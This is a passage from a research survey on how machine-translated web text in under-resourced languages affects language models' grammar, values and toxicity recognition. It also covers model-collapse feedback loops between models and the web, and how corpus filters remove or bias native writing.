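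The experiment suggests that these models learned little about recognizing abuse in Indonesian from text translated from English, but it doesn't show that the translations did harm. The larger model's 48.3 comes from training on translations and then 1 billion native tokens, while the 54.7 comes from training on 4.3 billion native tokens. Velasco and Roque report no toxicity score for a model trained on that 1 billion alone. If such a model scored below 48.3, the translations would have helped.

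### Traces of the source language

Doshi and colleagues found that the source language matters. Kunz then examined this with 24 source languages, from Swedish to Zulu, all translated into English. This is the reverse of the usual situation, but English has the best tests, which allows the effects to be studied in detail. Machine translation also tends to be better into English, so the effects may well be stronger in an under-resourced language.

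The translations come from FineTranslations, a dataset from Hugging Face, which also made FineWeb-2. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), the company used Google's Gemma 3 to translate pages in more than 500 languages into English. The dataset is mainly meant to improve translation out of English, but Hugging Face also tested the English translations as training text and found them about as good as ordinary English web text.

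Kunz trained 125-million-parameter models, each on 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of English translated from a single language. None predicted native English as well as a model trained on the same amount of native English. The company's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because standard tests can miss differences in translated text. In Swedish, Idahl and colleagues' standard tests couldn't distinguish between models trained on the output of three translation systems, though human raters had found clear differences in translation quality.

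More training data didn't eliminate the difference between models trained on translated text and the model trained on native text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On ordinary English web pages, the best translated-text model's perplexity was 32 percent higher than the native-text model's with 100 megabytes of training text, and 37 percent higher with 1 gigabyte. The native-text model had an advantage here because its training text came from the same collection as the test pages, but the relative gap also grew on news, textbooks and travel guides. On a grammar test, a few translated-text models matched or slightly beat the native-text model with 100 megabytes. With 1 gigabyte, every translated-text model scored lower, the best getting 74.4 percent against 75.4.

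A lasting gap could also come from random errors, because a model trained on them learns to expect mistakes and will always predict clean text a little worse. Better evidence of systematic errors is that the gap varies with the source language's syntax. With 1 gigabyte of text, models did better on English grammar when that syntax was more similar to English. The correlation was 0.61 across 17 languages, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The quality of the translation system didn't significantly predict grammar scores, though it strongly predicted perplexity.

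Models trained on translations from similar languages were also better at predicting each other's training text, though the correlation between similarity and perplexity was weak, at about −0.25. Random errors wouldn't produce either pattern, because they contain no information about the source language's grammar. The models are learning consistent traces that translation leaves in the text.

Some of those traces come from what people write about in each language. The text translated from Telugu contained almost twice as many names of people as ordinary English web text, which may be why most of the other models predicted it badly. The names show how a community's interests can survive translation, as in the advice articles described earlier. They have nothing to do with grammar or translation errors.

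The study measured only grammar and prediction. A model could learn to place adverbs as Swedish does without its answers about parental leave moving closer to Swedish views. Consistent traces make a consistent shift in values more plausible, because the same process could also copy a translation system's tendency to use harsh or polite words. The study doesn't show that this happens, or how large the shift would be.

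### The missing experiment

To test whether machine translation changes a model's values, researchers need to hold the subject and amount of text constant and ask the trained models questions about values. *KletterMix* (2026), a report on a German corpus made by translation, is a useful precedent for controlling the text. It trained 600-million-parameter models on 12 billion tokens from each of three German corpora, using the same model design, tokenizer and training schedule. Models trained on the translated corpus did well on held-out German text. However, the samples followed each corpus's own categories, so the subjects could still differ.

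Matching the subjects would not be enough, because translated English pages differ from native ones in both their authors and their wording. Three versions of the text could separate the two:

| Version | Training text | Authors | Machine-translated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Native pages | Speakers of the language | No |
| B | The same pages, translated into English and back | Speakers of the language | Yes |
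| C | English pages on the same subjects, translated into the language | English speakers | Yes |

The difference between A and B measures the effect of translation, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of who wrote the text. Suppose 55 out of 100 answers about marriage favor the parents after training on A, 52 after training on B and 40 after training on C. Translation would then account for 3 points of the 15-point gap between A and C, and authorship for the other 12, so a better translation system could remove at most 3 points.

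Version B's text is translated twice instead of once, which may exaggerate the traces of translation, and the second translation may undo consistent errors made in the first. Using a different system for each direction should reduce the second problem, and people fluent in both languages should read a sample. The first translation already exists for many languages, because FineTranslations pairs native pages with English translations.

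The rest of the design follows from the problems described so far:

- **Starting model.** The models in most of these experiments are too small to answer survey questions sensibly. Researchers could instead continue the pretraining of a larger open model that has seen little of the language, as the Chinese state-media experiment did, and keep one copy without the extra text for comparison.
- **Post-training.** Every copy should receive the same instruction training, preferably from examples that native speakers wrote and that avoid the subjects of the test.
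- **Questions and scoring.** Speakers of the language should write the questions, with the same precautions as in a comparison between languages, such as several wordings and control questions. At least two native raters should judge each answer without knowing which model wrote it.
- **Repetition.** Each version needs at least three training runs with different random starting points. Idahl and colleagues trained each of theirs only once, so they couldn't tell how much the results vary by chance.

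The number of questions needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, distinguishing 55 percent from 40 percent takes about 170 independent answers per model, and distinguishing 55 percent from 50 percent takes about 1,560. Detecting the 3-point effect of translation in the example would take more than 4,000, so a small study that found no effect would be weak evidence that translation has none.

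### How to mix translated and native text

Developers working in small languages can't wait for that experiment. A reasonable rule is to use all the clean native text available, aim for at least a tenth as much native text as translated text, and keep including native text until the end of training. This table shows the evidence for the rule and its limits. The second column gives the amount of native or general web text added, as a share of the translated text used earlier in training.

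| Study and language | Text added | Test | Before | After | Native text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues, Hindi | 10% | Understanding | 76.6 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| Doshi and colleagues, Gujarati | 10% | Understanding | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Indonesian | About 3% | Local-culture reasoning | 48.8 | 57.6 | – |
| Velasco and Roque, Tamil, 774M | 52% | Sentiment | 90.6 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
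| Velasco and Roque, Indonesian, 774M | 34% | Toxicity | 45.2 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

A tenth native text was enough for general understanding in Hindi and Gujarati, but a third still left almost 70% of the toxicity gap. The rule is a minimum, and nobody has found a proportion that is enough for local norms. None of these studies compared proportions to find the best one. The advice to finish with native text rests on the order these studies happened to use and on the likelihood that text used late in training has more influence.

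In a very small language, reaching even a tenth may require repeating the native text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a study of how to combine scarce and plentiful text, gives the number of passes as

$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where $D_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens in the training run, $h$ is the share devoted to the scarce text and $D_{\text{target}}$ is the number of different tokens of it that exist. If a language has 200 million native tokens and they are to make up a tenth of a 10-billion-token run, the model will see each one five times. That is within the limit of ten passes used for MADLAD-400. With only 20 million, it would see each one 50 times and probably memorize much of the text, so the developer should use a smaller run or accept a lower share.

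Developers can also mix in text from English or another high-resource language without translating it. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports that adding such text to scarce Arabic data improved how well the model predicted Arabic by the same amount as two to three times more Arabic text would have. This keeps machine translation out of the Arabic data, though the model may still carry over views from the other language.

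Native text matters most on subjects where communities differ. If a corpus is 20 percent native but its native pages are mostly football reports, nearly all its text about marriage may still be translated. Developers should calculate the native share separately for subjects such as family, religion and insults, and collect more native text on subjects where that share is low. Velasco and Roque give similar advice for labelled examples: translate them for tasks like sentiment analysis, and spend the annotation budget on native examples for tasks like toxicity detection.

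## Estimating the feedback between models and the web

The training experiments above stop after one generation, but on the web the process can continue. A weak translator produces faulty text, people publish it, a crawler collects the pages, and developers train a new model on the crawl. When people translate with the new model, it adds its own errors to the ones it learned. There is evidence for each of these steps, but no published study appears to have followed a single error through all four in an under-resourced language.

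### Weak translators and the pages people make with them

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia is the clearest case of the first two steps. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the edition's manager had deleted almost everything in it. In September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close it. A committee member wrote in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental Greenlandic translators, and later tools such as Google Translate, which frequently produced nonsense. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. The remaining content will move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions, but closing the edition can't remove the deleted pages from older crawls.

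Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know the editions well, but their figures are estimates rather than counts from a sample. The figures also describe the share of articles, which may differ from the share of text because articles vary in length.

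*Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* (Evans, 2026) describes how the National Library of Wales used ChatGPT, under supervision, to summarize and translate English material for 1,000 Welsh biographies. Almost every text needed small corrections. For example, the model frequently translated "silent films" as the Welsh for "quiet films". Some mistakes recurred across all the articles, so Evans could correct them in bulk, but they would have been systematic errors if left uncorrected.

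Even large Wikipedia editions struggle to check machine-translated articles. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* described the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate articles with language models. In one draft about a French noble family, the page cited for the family's origin didn't mention the family. English Wikipedia's editors decided to block any OKA translator who received four justified warnings for such errors within six months and then made another. They also decided to allow the deletion of a blocked translator's work unless another editor vouched for it.

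OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, replied in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that editors had flagged well under 1 percent of the project's 10,000 articles for such problems. That figure is a weak guide to the error rate, because editors can flag problems only in articles they check. A better guide is OKA's own evaluation of 119 articles, in which translators changed 27 percent of the AI-generated text before publication, and 5 to 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning. If all 1,068 hours in the evaluation went into those articles, each took about nine hours. OKA expected translators to produce 5 to 20 articles in a week of up to 40 hours, according to a job advertisement quoted by 404 Media. That is two to eight hours per article, so routine work may get less checking.

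English Wikipedia has since prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule, which still allows translation from other editions into English. Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline requires a reviewer skilled in both languages. Neither rule covers translation from English into small languages, which have the fewest reviewers. In one month, Evans counted nearly 39,000 active editors on English Wikipedia and 29 on the Welsh edition. Since October 2026, the visual editor on every Wikipedia, including the small editions, has warned users who paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot.

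### From the page to the next model

Crawlers routinely collect Wikipedia, and small-language corpora depend heavily on it. CulturaX's Lombard text contains bot-written Wikipedia stubs. These aren't translations, but they show that mass-produced Wikipedia pages can end up in a crawl and get past its filters.

The last step has the least evidence. Developers do train on these corpora, as the makers of Apertus did with FineWeb-2, but it isn't known whether a mistranslation in a language like Greenlandic has ever reappeared in a later model's output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google's researchers took the possibility seriously enough to watermark their translations. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a developer recognize its own output and leave it out of training, but it doesn't help the developer filter out another company's translations.

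Some developers feed machine-translated text back into training without it passing through the web. *BYOL* (2026), a project for adding languages to language models, translates cleaned English text into languages with very little data and trains further translation systems on the result. For those languages it also translates a user's question into English, has an English-centred model answer it, and translates the answer back. People who post these answers online add more machine-translated text to the web.

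### A simple model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for a real language. Suppose that a share *m* of every model's training text is machine-made and that the rest is native text without distortion. Each model reproduces the distortion in its training text and adds an amount *b*. If one model's training text has distortion $d_t$, the next model's has

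$$d_{t+1}=m\,(d_t+b)$$

The distortion stops changing when both sides are equal, at

$$d^*=\frac{mb}{1-m}$$

Distortion settles at *b* when half the text is machine-made, at 9*b* when 90 percent is, and at 19*b* when 95 percent is. In a language where most text is machine-made, a five-point error in *m* can therefore double the estimated distortion. If the volunteers' estimates for the four African-language Wikipedias applied to all the training text in those languages, distortion would settle between 0.7*b* and 1.5*b*.

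The fraction *m*/(1−*m*) is the ratio of machine-made to native text, which makes the effect of each remedy easy to calculate. In this invented example, each pass moves the answers to a question by 2 percentage points:

| Change | Machine-made text (million words) | Native text (million words) | *b* (points) | Distortion settles at (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| A filter removes half the machine-made text | 40 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
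| A filter removes three quarters of the machine-made text and a quarter of the native text | 20 | 15 | 2 | 2.7 |
| A better translator adds half as much distortion | 80 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Speakers publish 20 million more words | 80 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Better translator and more native text | 80 | 40 | 1 | 2 |

Fresh native text is hard but possible to produce. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a Wikipedia edition in Nawat, spoken mainly in El Salvador, won official recognition in January 2026 after 16 years in the Wikimedia Incubator. It had been dormant for years until a group revived it by recruiting and training community members.

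The model treats *m* and *b* as constant, although both change. It also has no upper limit, so if *b* were 12 points, 9*b* would be 108 points, which is impossible for a percentage. Finally, it leaves out people who pick up a mistranslation from a website and repeat it in their own writing, which would distort the native text too.

Distortion also takes time to build up. It reaches 88 percent of its final level after three generations at *m* = 0.5, but only about half after seven generations at *m* = 0.9. If developers released one model a year, the ninefold distortion would be decades away, and translation technology is unlikely to stay the same that long.

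A further assumption is that models repeat the proportions they learn. Taori and Hashimoto proved a similar result on that condition. In their setting, people add new human-made and model-made examples in fixed proportions to everything collected before. If training never increases a bias by more than δ, the bias in a model's output never exceeds that in the original human data by more than

$$\frac{\delta}{1-m}$$

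with *m* now the machine-made share of the new examples. This agrees with the simple model, in which a model's output carries *b* more distortion than its training text:

$$\frac{mb}{1-m}+b=\frac{b}{1-m}$$

The condition often fails. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that samples labels in proportion will label about two thirds of the women "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label all of them "nurse", and the next model is trained on those labels. Translation systems are closer to the second kind, since they usually output the most likely wording. Their *b* can be very large wherever one wording has a narrow majority.

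Only distortion that translators learn and pass on builds up in this way. The views of English authors don't. Take the earlier marriage example, in which a model trained without translations sided with the parents 55 times out of 100. If translated English pages do so 20 times and make up 90 percent of the text, the mixture does so

$$0.9\times 20+0.1\times 55=23.5$$

times out of 100. Later translations of English pages bring in the same 20 again, so the mixture can't go below it unless the translators add a lean of their own. Even so, the first pass has already moved the answers by 31.5 points. In a small language, authorship could matter more than any amount of compounding.

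### Models trained on their own output

Researchers have studied such loops mostly under the name of model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models as developers train them on more and more AI-generated data. The outcome depends heavily on whether the older text is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that the squared error of a simple linear model grows in proportion to the number of generations if each model's output replaces all earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if the output accumulates beside that data.

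That limit is π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's error, which gives *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. With equal batches of data, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its random error counts for a tenth and its squared error for a hundredth. The contributions add up to

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

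This reassuring result applies to random error. Systematic errors add up without being squared. If every model is biased by *b* in the same direction and no new native text arrives, the contributions are *b*, *b*/2, *b*/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The last column below applies this reasoning to the tenth model's output.

| What happens to the text | Squared random error, compared with the first model | Systematic distortion |
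|---|---|---|
| New machine text replaces everything earlier | 10 times | 10*b* |
| It accumulates, with no new native text | 1.55 times | 2.9*b*, still rising |
| It accumulates beside equal amounts of new native text | Lower than the first model's | 1.7*b*, with a ceiling of 2*b* |

A small language with a few active writers and many translated pages most resembles the middle row. Its old native text survives, so assuming full replacement is too pessimistic, but native writers add little new text. The Greenlandic Wikipedia, for example, had almost no growth in its last five years. The first row fits better when a developer trains on machine translations alone, as in the Swahili half of one experiment described earlier, or when a local newspaper's site disappears and later crawls contain only the translated pages. English is nearer the third row, because people still write a lot of it.

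Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for similar reasons that collapse would hurt low-resource communities most. Generated text can more easily outweigh real text when there is little of it, and collapse starts with what is rare in the data, which often includes a community's own words and views. They offer this as a hypothesis about small languages and acknowledge that collapse may be less severe in practice than small experiments and theoretical models suggest.

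They also cite results in which even about 1 percent synthetic data slows the improvement that more data normally brings. The apparent conflict with the work on accumulation comes partly from different definitions of collapse. *Position* (2025), an earlier paper on the term's definition, distinguishes error that grows without limit from other kinds of harm. Error can stay bounded and still stop falling as a corpus grows. Even that would be a serious problem for efforts to help a language catch up by collecting more text.

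Few of these studies measure social bias. Taori and Hashimoto simulated the feedback loop in three settings. Bias stayed stable in image classification with skewed labels, but gender bias grew significantly in a system that labelled people's roles in pictures. In text generation, toxicity and repetition grew, and sampling was considerably more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable wording. In the image classification test, retraining on newer data improved accuracy while increasing the bias, so a rising quality score is not evidence that the loop is harmless.

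*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes how language models trained on synthetic biographies amplify bias, and compares them with a model trained repeatedly on human-written ones. The comparison matters because repeated training could change a model's biases even without synthetic text.

There is even less evidence on chains of translation. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had models revise their own translations up to ten times in four language directions. The models' ratings of their own work rose, but its measured quality did not. This suggests that a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own translations if they will be used to train the next model, although the study tested revision, not retraining, and didn't measure social values.

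### Whether better translators will outrun the old pages

The most hopeful reply is that translators improve faster than bad pages accumulate. In the simple model, if *m* is 0.8 and *b* halves with each generation, distortion in the training text peaks at 1.04 times the original *b* in the second generation and then declines, instead of climbing to 4*b*.

There is some evidence for such improvement. Zimmermann found that language models gave OKA's translators clearer drafts than older translation software did, leaving them more time to check claims against sources. Evans got much better Welsh by asking ChatGPT to summarize and then translate, and found very few factual mistakes. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes a working AI translator made for the newspaper *Sermitsiaq*, which has published every article in both Danish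 and Greenlandic since 1958. Such an archive is ideal training material, but few languages of Greenlandic's size have one.

The Greenlandic case also shows why a good translator may not be enough. The newspaper had its tool by May 2024, yet the Wikipedia edition closed in September 2025, partly because of nonsense from other tools. The size of *b* depends on which tools people use, and they usually use whatever is free and easy to find. This is one reason control over the tools matters. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports that developers of language technology for Inuktitut, a related language in Canada, want it to remain community-owned for a different reason, to counter malicious uses of AI.

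Old pages also fade slowly if later models go on learning from them. Suppose that translators stopped adding distortion today but still repeated what they had learned. In a corpus that keeps its old text and has grown to *n* times its present size, the remaining distortion would be roughly

$$d_0\,n^{-(1-m)}$$

where $d_0$ is today's distortion and *m* is the machine-made share of the new text. At *m* = 0.5, the corpus would have to quadruple to halve the distortion. At *m* = 0.9, it would have to grow about a thousandfold. Developers can avoid the wait by removing the old pages or training mainly on newer text, provided they can tell which pages are which.

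None of this evidence compares the two speeds directly. It concerns accuracy and fluency, and a more accurate translation also preserves more of the English author's assumptions. The reply is therefore fairly convincing about nonsense and mistranslated words, but much less so about whose views the text expresses.

### What to monitor from crawl to crawl

Each crawl collects many old pages again, so a change in the whole corpus may be too small to notice. An auditor should instead measure the ratio of machine-made to native text among pages at new addresses. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent machine-made pages takes a sample of about 385 pages from each crawl, assuming that readers or detectors classify them correctly. The auditor should measure the detectors' error rates again for each crawl, because machine translators change. The auditor should also break the count down by subject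 and record how many words known native publishers have added. The auditor can easily track the number of active Wikipedia editors as an early warning, because a drop means fewer people are available to correct the pages.

To track *b*, the auditor can repeat the earlier neutral-sentence test every year on the tools speakers use most. The test sentences must stay offline. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang et al. (2026) estimate that language models have affected Wikipedia articles by about 1 percent in certain categories, and warn that translation tests based on Wikipedia could give inflated scores if text influenced by language models gets into them.

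Recurring mistakes can be used to trace the whole loop. One good candidate is the Welsh for "quiet films", which a fluent writer would rarely use for silent films. An auditor could count how often it replaces the correct term in successive crawls, then train the same small model on each crawl with identical settings and count again in its output. If the mistake became more common in the crawl and then in the model trained on it, while a copy trained on the earlier crawl stayed the same, that would be direct evidence for the third and fourth steps in a specific language. The auditor could also test these models on a fixed set of value questions. Since only the crawl would differ between them, a new design or new post-training could not explain a shift in their answers.

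## Filtering, and testing whether the distortion is gone or hidden

The simple model of feedback between language models and the web treated all native text as interchangeable. Real filters remove some kinds of native writing far more often than others, so a filter can delete most of the bad translations and still leave a language model with the views of a narrower group of speakers.

| Filter | What it removes | What it misses | Native text most at risk |
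|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Other languages, gibberish | Machine translation into the right language | Dialects, pages that mix languages |
| Alignment and quality-estimation scores | Unrelated or untranslated pairs | Similar sentences that state different facts | Good translations in languages the scorer handles badly |
| Multi-way parallelism | Text translated into many languages at once | Translation into a single language | Originals that others have translated widely |
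| Quality rules and classifiers | Lists, boilerplate, repetition | Fluent translations, propaganda | Short, personal or informal writing |
| Banned words | Much pornography, many slurs | Abuse that uses no listed word | Slang, health advice, writing by and about minorities |
| Blocked addresses | Known pornographic, spam or propaganda sites | New addresses, reprints | Social media and forums |

The last column is partly inferred, because most of the evidence about whose text filters remove comes from English. The order of the steps varies. For FineWeb-2, Penedo and colleagues blocked the web addresses of adult sites before extracting any text, then identified languages, removed near-duplicates and applied rules about the form of each page.

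### Language identification

A language identifier gives each page a label and a confidence score, and the developer chooses the score below which to discard the page. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text selected at different thresholds. Arabic and Russian worked best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili worked best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65 percent of the pages labelled Swahili. They then set the threshold for every language with one formula,

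$$\text{threshold}=\max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median}-\sigma\}\}$$

where the median and the standard deviation σ describe the confidence scores of all pages with that label.

Small languages needed a further filtering step because pages in a larger, related language can outnumber their own. In about a third of the languages, more than 10 percent of documents contained none of the words that are common in that language and rare elsewhere. Penedo and colleagues deleted these documents unless the web address pointed to the language. In a manual check of three languages, this improved precision (the share of kept text that is in the right language) by almost 30 percent in some cases.

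Kreutzer and colleagues measured how much good text this kind of cleaning discards. On the CCAligned pairs they had audited, the simple language identifier behind mC4 had an average precision of only 40.6 percent. They then trained a better, transformer-based identifier and used it to filter the corpora in which fewer than half the pairs were correct. Median precision rose from 13.8 to 43.9 percent, but the filter discarded 77.5 percent of the good sentences.

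Filtering raised the share of correct sentences from 8 to 80 percent in the Lingala data and from 2 to 33 percent in the Oromo data. It also cut the datasets from about 22,000 sentences each to 3,000 for Lingala and 1,000 for Oromo, and both reportedly lost half of their correct sentences. The percentages are rough because they come from samples of 100 lines. For Lingala, they give about 1,760 correct sentences before filtering and 2,400 after, which is impossible if the filter only removed text.

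Filters probably don't remove good sentences at random, so they may leave a corpus less representative as well as smaller. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters over pages from 10.3 million English-language websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people, places and products that the identifiers mistook for foreign text.

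Many speakers of under-resourced languages mix in a larger language when they write online. If language identifiers fail on their pages in the same way, a Swahili corpus would lose chat and comments full of English words but keep edited news.

### Alignment and quality-estimation scores

Fernando and colleagues used three encoders to rank English, Sinhala and Tamil bitext by similarity. Each encoder put a different kind of junk near the top. XLM-R, for example, gave high scores to short strings with numbers, acronyms or web addresses that were identical on both sides.

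Simple rules removed much of this junk. The researchers deleted near-duplicates (ignoring numbers and punctuation), sentences of fewer than five words, text that a language identifier didn't confidently assign to the right language, and pairs with suspicious ratios of length or of words to symbols. They then took the top 100,000 pairs again and retrained the translation systems. For English to Tamil with CCAligned and XLM-R, the chrF++ score rose from 17.4 to 41.7.

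However, the rules could leave a corpus with far more mistranslated pairs. Professional translators read 100 random pairs from each top 100,000, before and after the cleaning. The most extreme case was English–Tamil text from CCMatrix, ranked by XLM-R:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 8.7% | 34.7% |
| Untranslated text | 84.0% | 7.7% |
| Right languages, wrong translation | 5.7% | 56.0% |
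| chrF++ score of the trained system | 5.9 | 23.4 |

Each training set had 100,000 pairs, so the number of mistranslated pairs rose from about 5,700 to about 56,000 while the translation score quadrupled. Mistranslations do the most harm when the same one recurs, but the translators didn't record whether these recurred. The share of mistranslated pairs rose in eight of the nine CCMatrix comparisons but only three of the nine CCAligned comparisons, so the effect depends heavily on the corpus.

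Quality estimation might catch such pairs, because it scores the translation itself. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested nine scoring models on professional translations in 41,412 directions. A good scorer should rate these translations close to 1, but in 18.3 percent of the directions, even the best scorer's average was below 0.5. Discarding everything under 0.5 in those directions could remove much of the professional work. Scores were higher when the model's documentation listed the target language as supported. Qwen3-4B, for instance, averaged 0.65 when only the target language was listed and 0.41 when only the source language was.

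The researchers suggest choosing a scorer and a threshold separately for each direction. That is sensible, but their test isn't enough to make those choices because it contained only good translations. A model that gave every pair full marks would have come first. They also didn't train anything on the selected text. Before using a scorer as a filter, a developer should test it on bad translations too, including ones that are accurate except for a harsher tone.

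### Multi-way parallelism

Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering both bitext and ordinary text by the number of languages in which each sentence appears. This would catch the translated advice articles even when the translation is fluent, which most other filters can't do.

A single cutoff would affect languages very differently. Removing every sentence found in eight or more languages would delete about 12 percent of the sentences in the collection, but a much larger share in the smallest languages. There, it would also remove scripture and health leaflets that people translated by hand.

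The count also doesn't distinguish originals from translations. If a speech given in Swahili is translated into ten languages, the filter deletes the original along with the translations. A high count is a better reason to inspect the site than to delete the page. Dataset builders can then keep pages from known native publishers and remove those that contain code from a translation plug-in.

### Rules and classifiers for quality

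FineWeb-2 filters pages by their form, such as how much they repeat themselves and whether they contain at least two of the language's most common words. Penedo and colleagues derived several of the cutoffs from each language's Wikipedia. For one group of rules, they set each cutoff to exclude 10 percent of the reference text. For languages without a Wikipedia, they used the language identifier's training text, which is often the Bible. A page therefore passes more easily if its form resembles an encyclopedia article or a chapter of scripture. A forum thread of short lines without full stops is probably more likely to fail, though Penedo and colleagues didn't report removal rates by type of writing.

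Removing duplicates also changes whose text a model is trained on. In the second HPLT release, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages, partly because the same articles turned up in several crawls. For the third release, Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, and the number of such languages fell to seven. The share from Bible sites was harder to reduce, and they still supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages.

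Penedo and colleagues also removed duplicates, but then proposed repeating some pages up to ten times. They grouped pages by how many copies each had originally, and gave the most repetitions to the groups that failed the other filters least often. In French, pages with a single copy and pages with the most copies failed unusually often, so they were not repeated. Repeating pages this way raised test scores. It probably also gives more weight to institutions, whose pages stay online for years and get reprinted, than to a personal blog that a crawler collected once.

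Some developers also train a classifier to recognise good text. OpenAI trained the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher.

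Subject and style also affected the filter's scores. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, other things being equal. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The scores did not track the factual reliability of news sources or success in literary awards. Such a filter puts a short first-person account of a marriage at a disadvantage, although a model may learn more about local values from it than from a long report on an election.

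The later study by Lucy and colleagues found similar biases in other filters. A classifier trained on Wikipedia removed pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "dental assistant" about twice as often as the average page, and gave high scores to pages by composers and sopranos. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower across the quality classifiers.

But filters do not always favour institutions. In the same study, nearly all ten filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even on the same topic. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and one widely used set of rules removed 28.3 percent of them, compared with 25.9 percent of individuals' pages. In an under-resourced language, filters could favour either group, so an auditor has to measure the effect. Developers who translate English quality labels to train a classifier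 for other languages, as the EuroLLM team did, should check this with particular care.

### Banned words and blocked sites

C4, the English counterpart of mC4, excludes any page that contains a word from a list made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines 100,000 of the excluded pages. Only 31 percent belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

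The list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so some will be wrong. The list explains only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11 percent without the list.

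Word lists for small languages are often worse, as the NLLB project's test showed. A filter that uses such a list can miss most abuse and still remove a clinic's page about contraception.

Even an accurate filter could make a model worse at recognising abuse if it deletes every native page that contains an insult. The Indonesian models trained on translations were poor at recognising toxic comments, probably because they had seen few local insults. For a model that will moderate a forum, it may be better to keep some pages with insults and label them as abusive.

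Blocking web addresses avoids having to interpret words, but its accuracy depends on the list. OSCAR's 2022 release identifies adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools commonly use to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the list covers sites where users may post adult material, including several social networks. In a language whose speakers mostly write on social networks, deleting those sites could remove much of the informal text.

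Such lists also include addresses for specific reasons, such as pornography or fraud, so publishers with a strong viewpoint and clean pages remain. For example, the state-media pages that Li and colleagues counted in FineWeb-2 had passed all its filters.

Choosing which sites to include can usefully shift the attitudes in a corpus. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotional words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in *New York Times* articles and was absent in Al Jazeera articles. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* suggests that careful site selection might reduce this kind of bias, but warns that controlling many biases at once this way would be very hard.

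### The case for filtering, and a test of it in Basque

Filtering has a strong record on the measures that developers use. Penedo and colleagues found that each stage of their pipeline improved test scores, and models trained on FineWeb-2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. The strict filter for one-sided insults removed most of the toxicity that translation systems had added. Pornography, which was common in some CCAligned languages, made up under 2 percent of HPLT 3.0's documents in most languages that readers checked. (An automatic count of common phrases did find more adult and betting text in some languages than in the previous release.)

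Some of these gains probably help with values too. Removing pornography and translated advice articles also removes whatever assumptions they carry, and even an imperfect filter can slow the feedback between models and the web.

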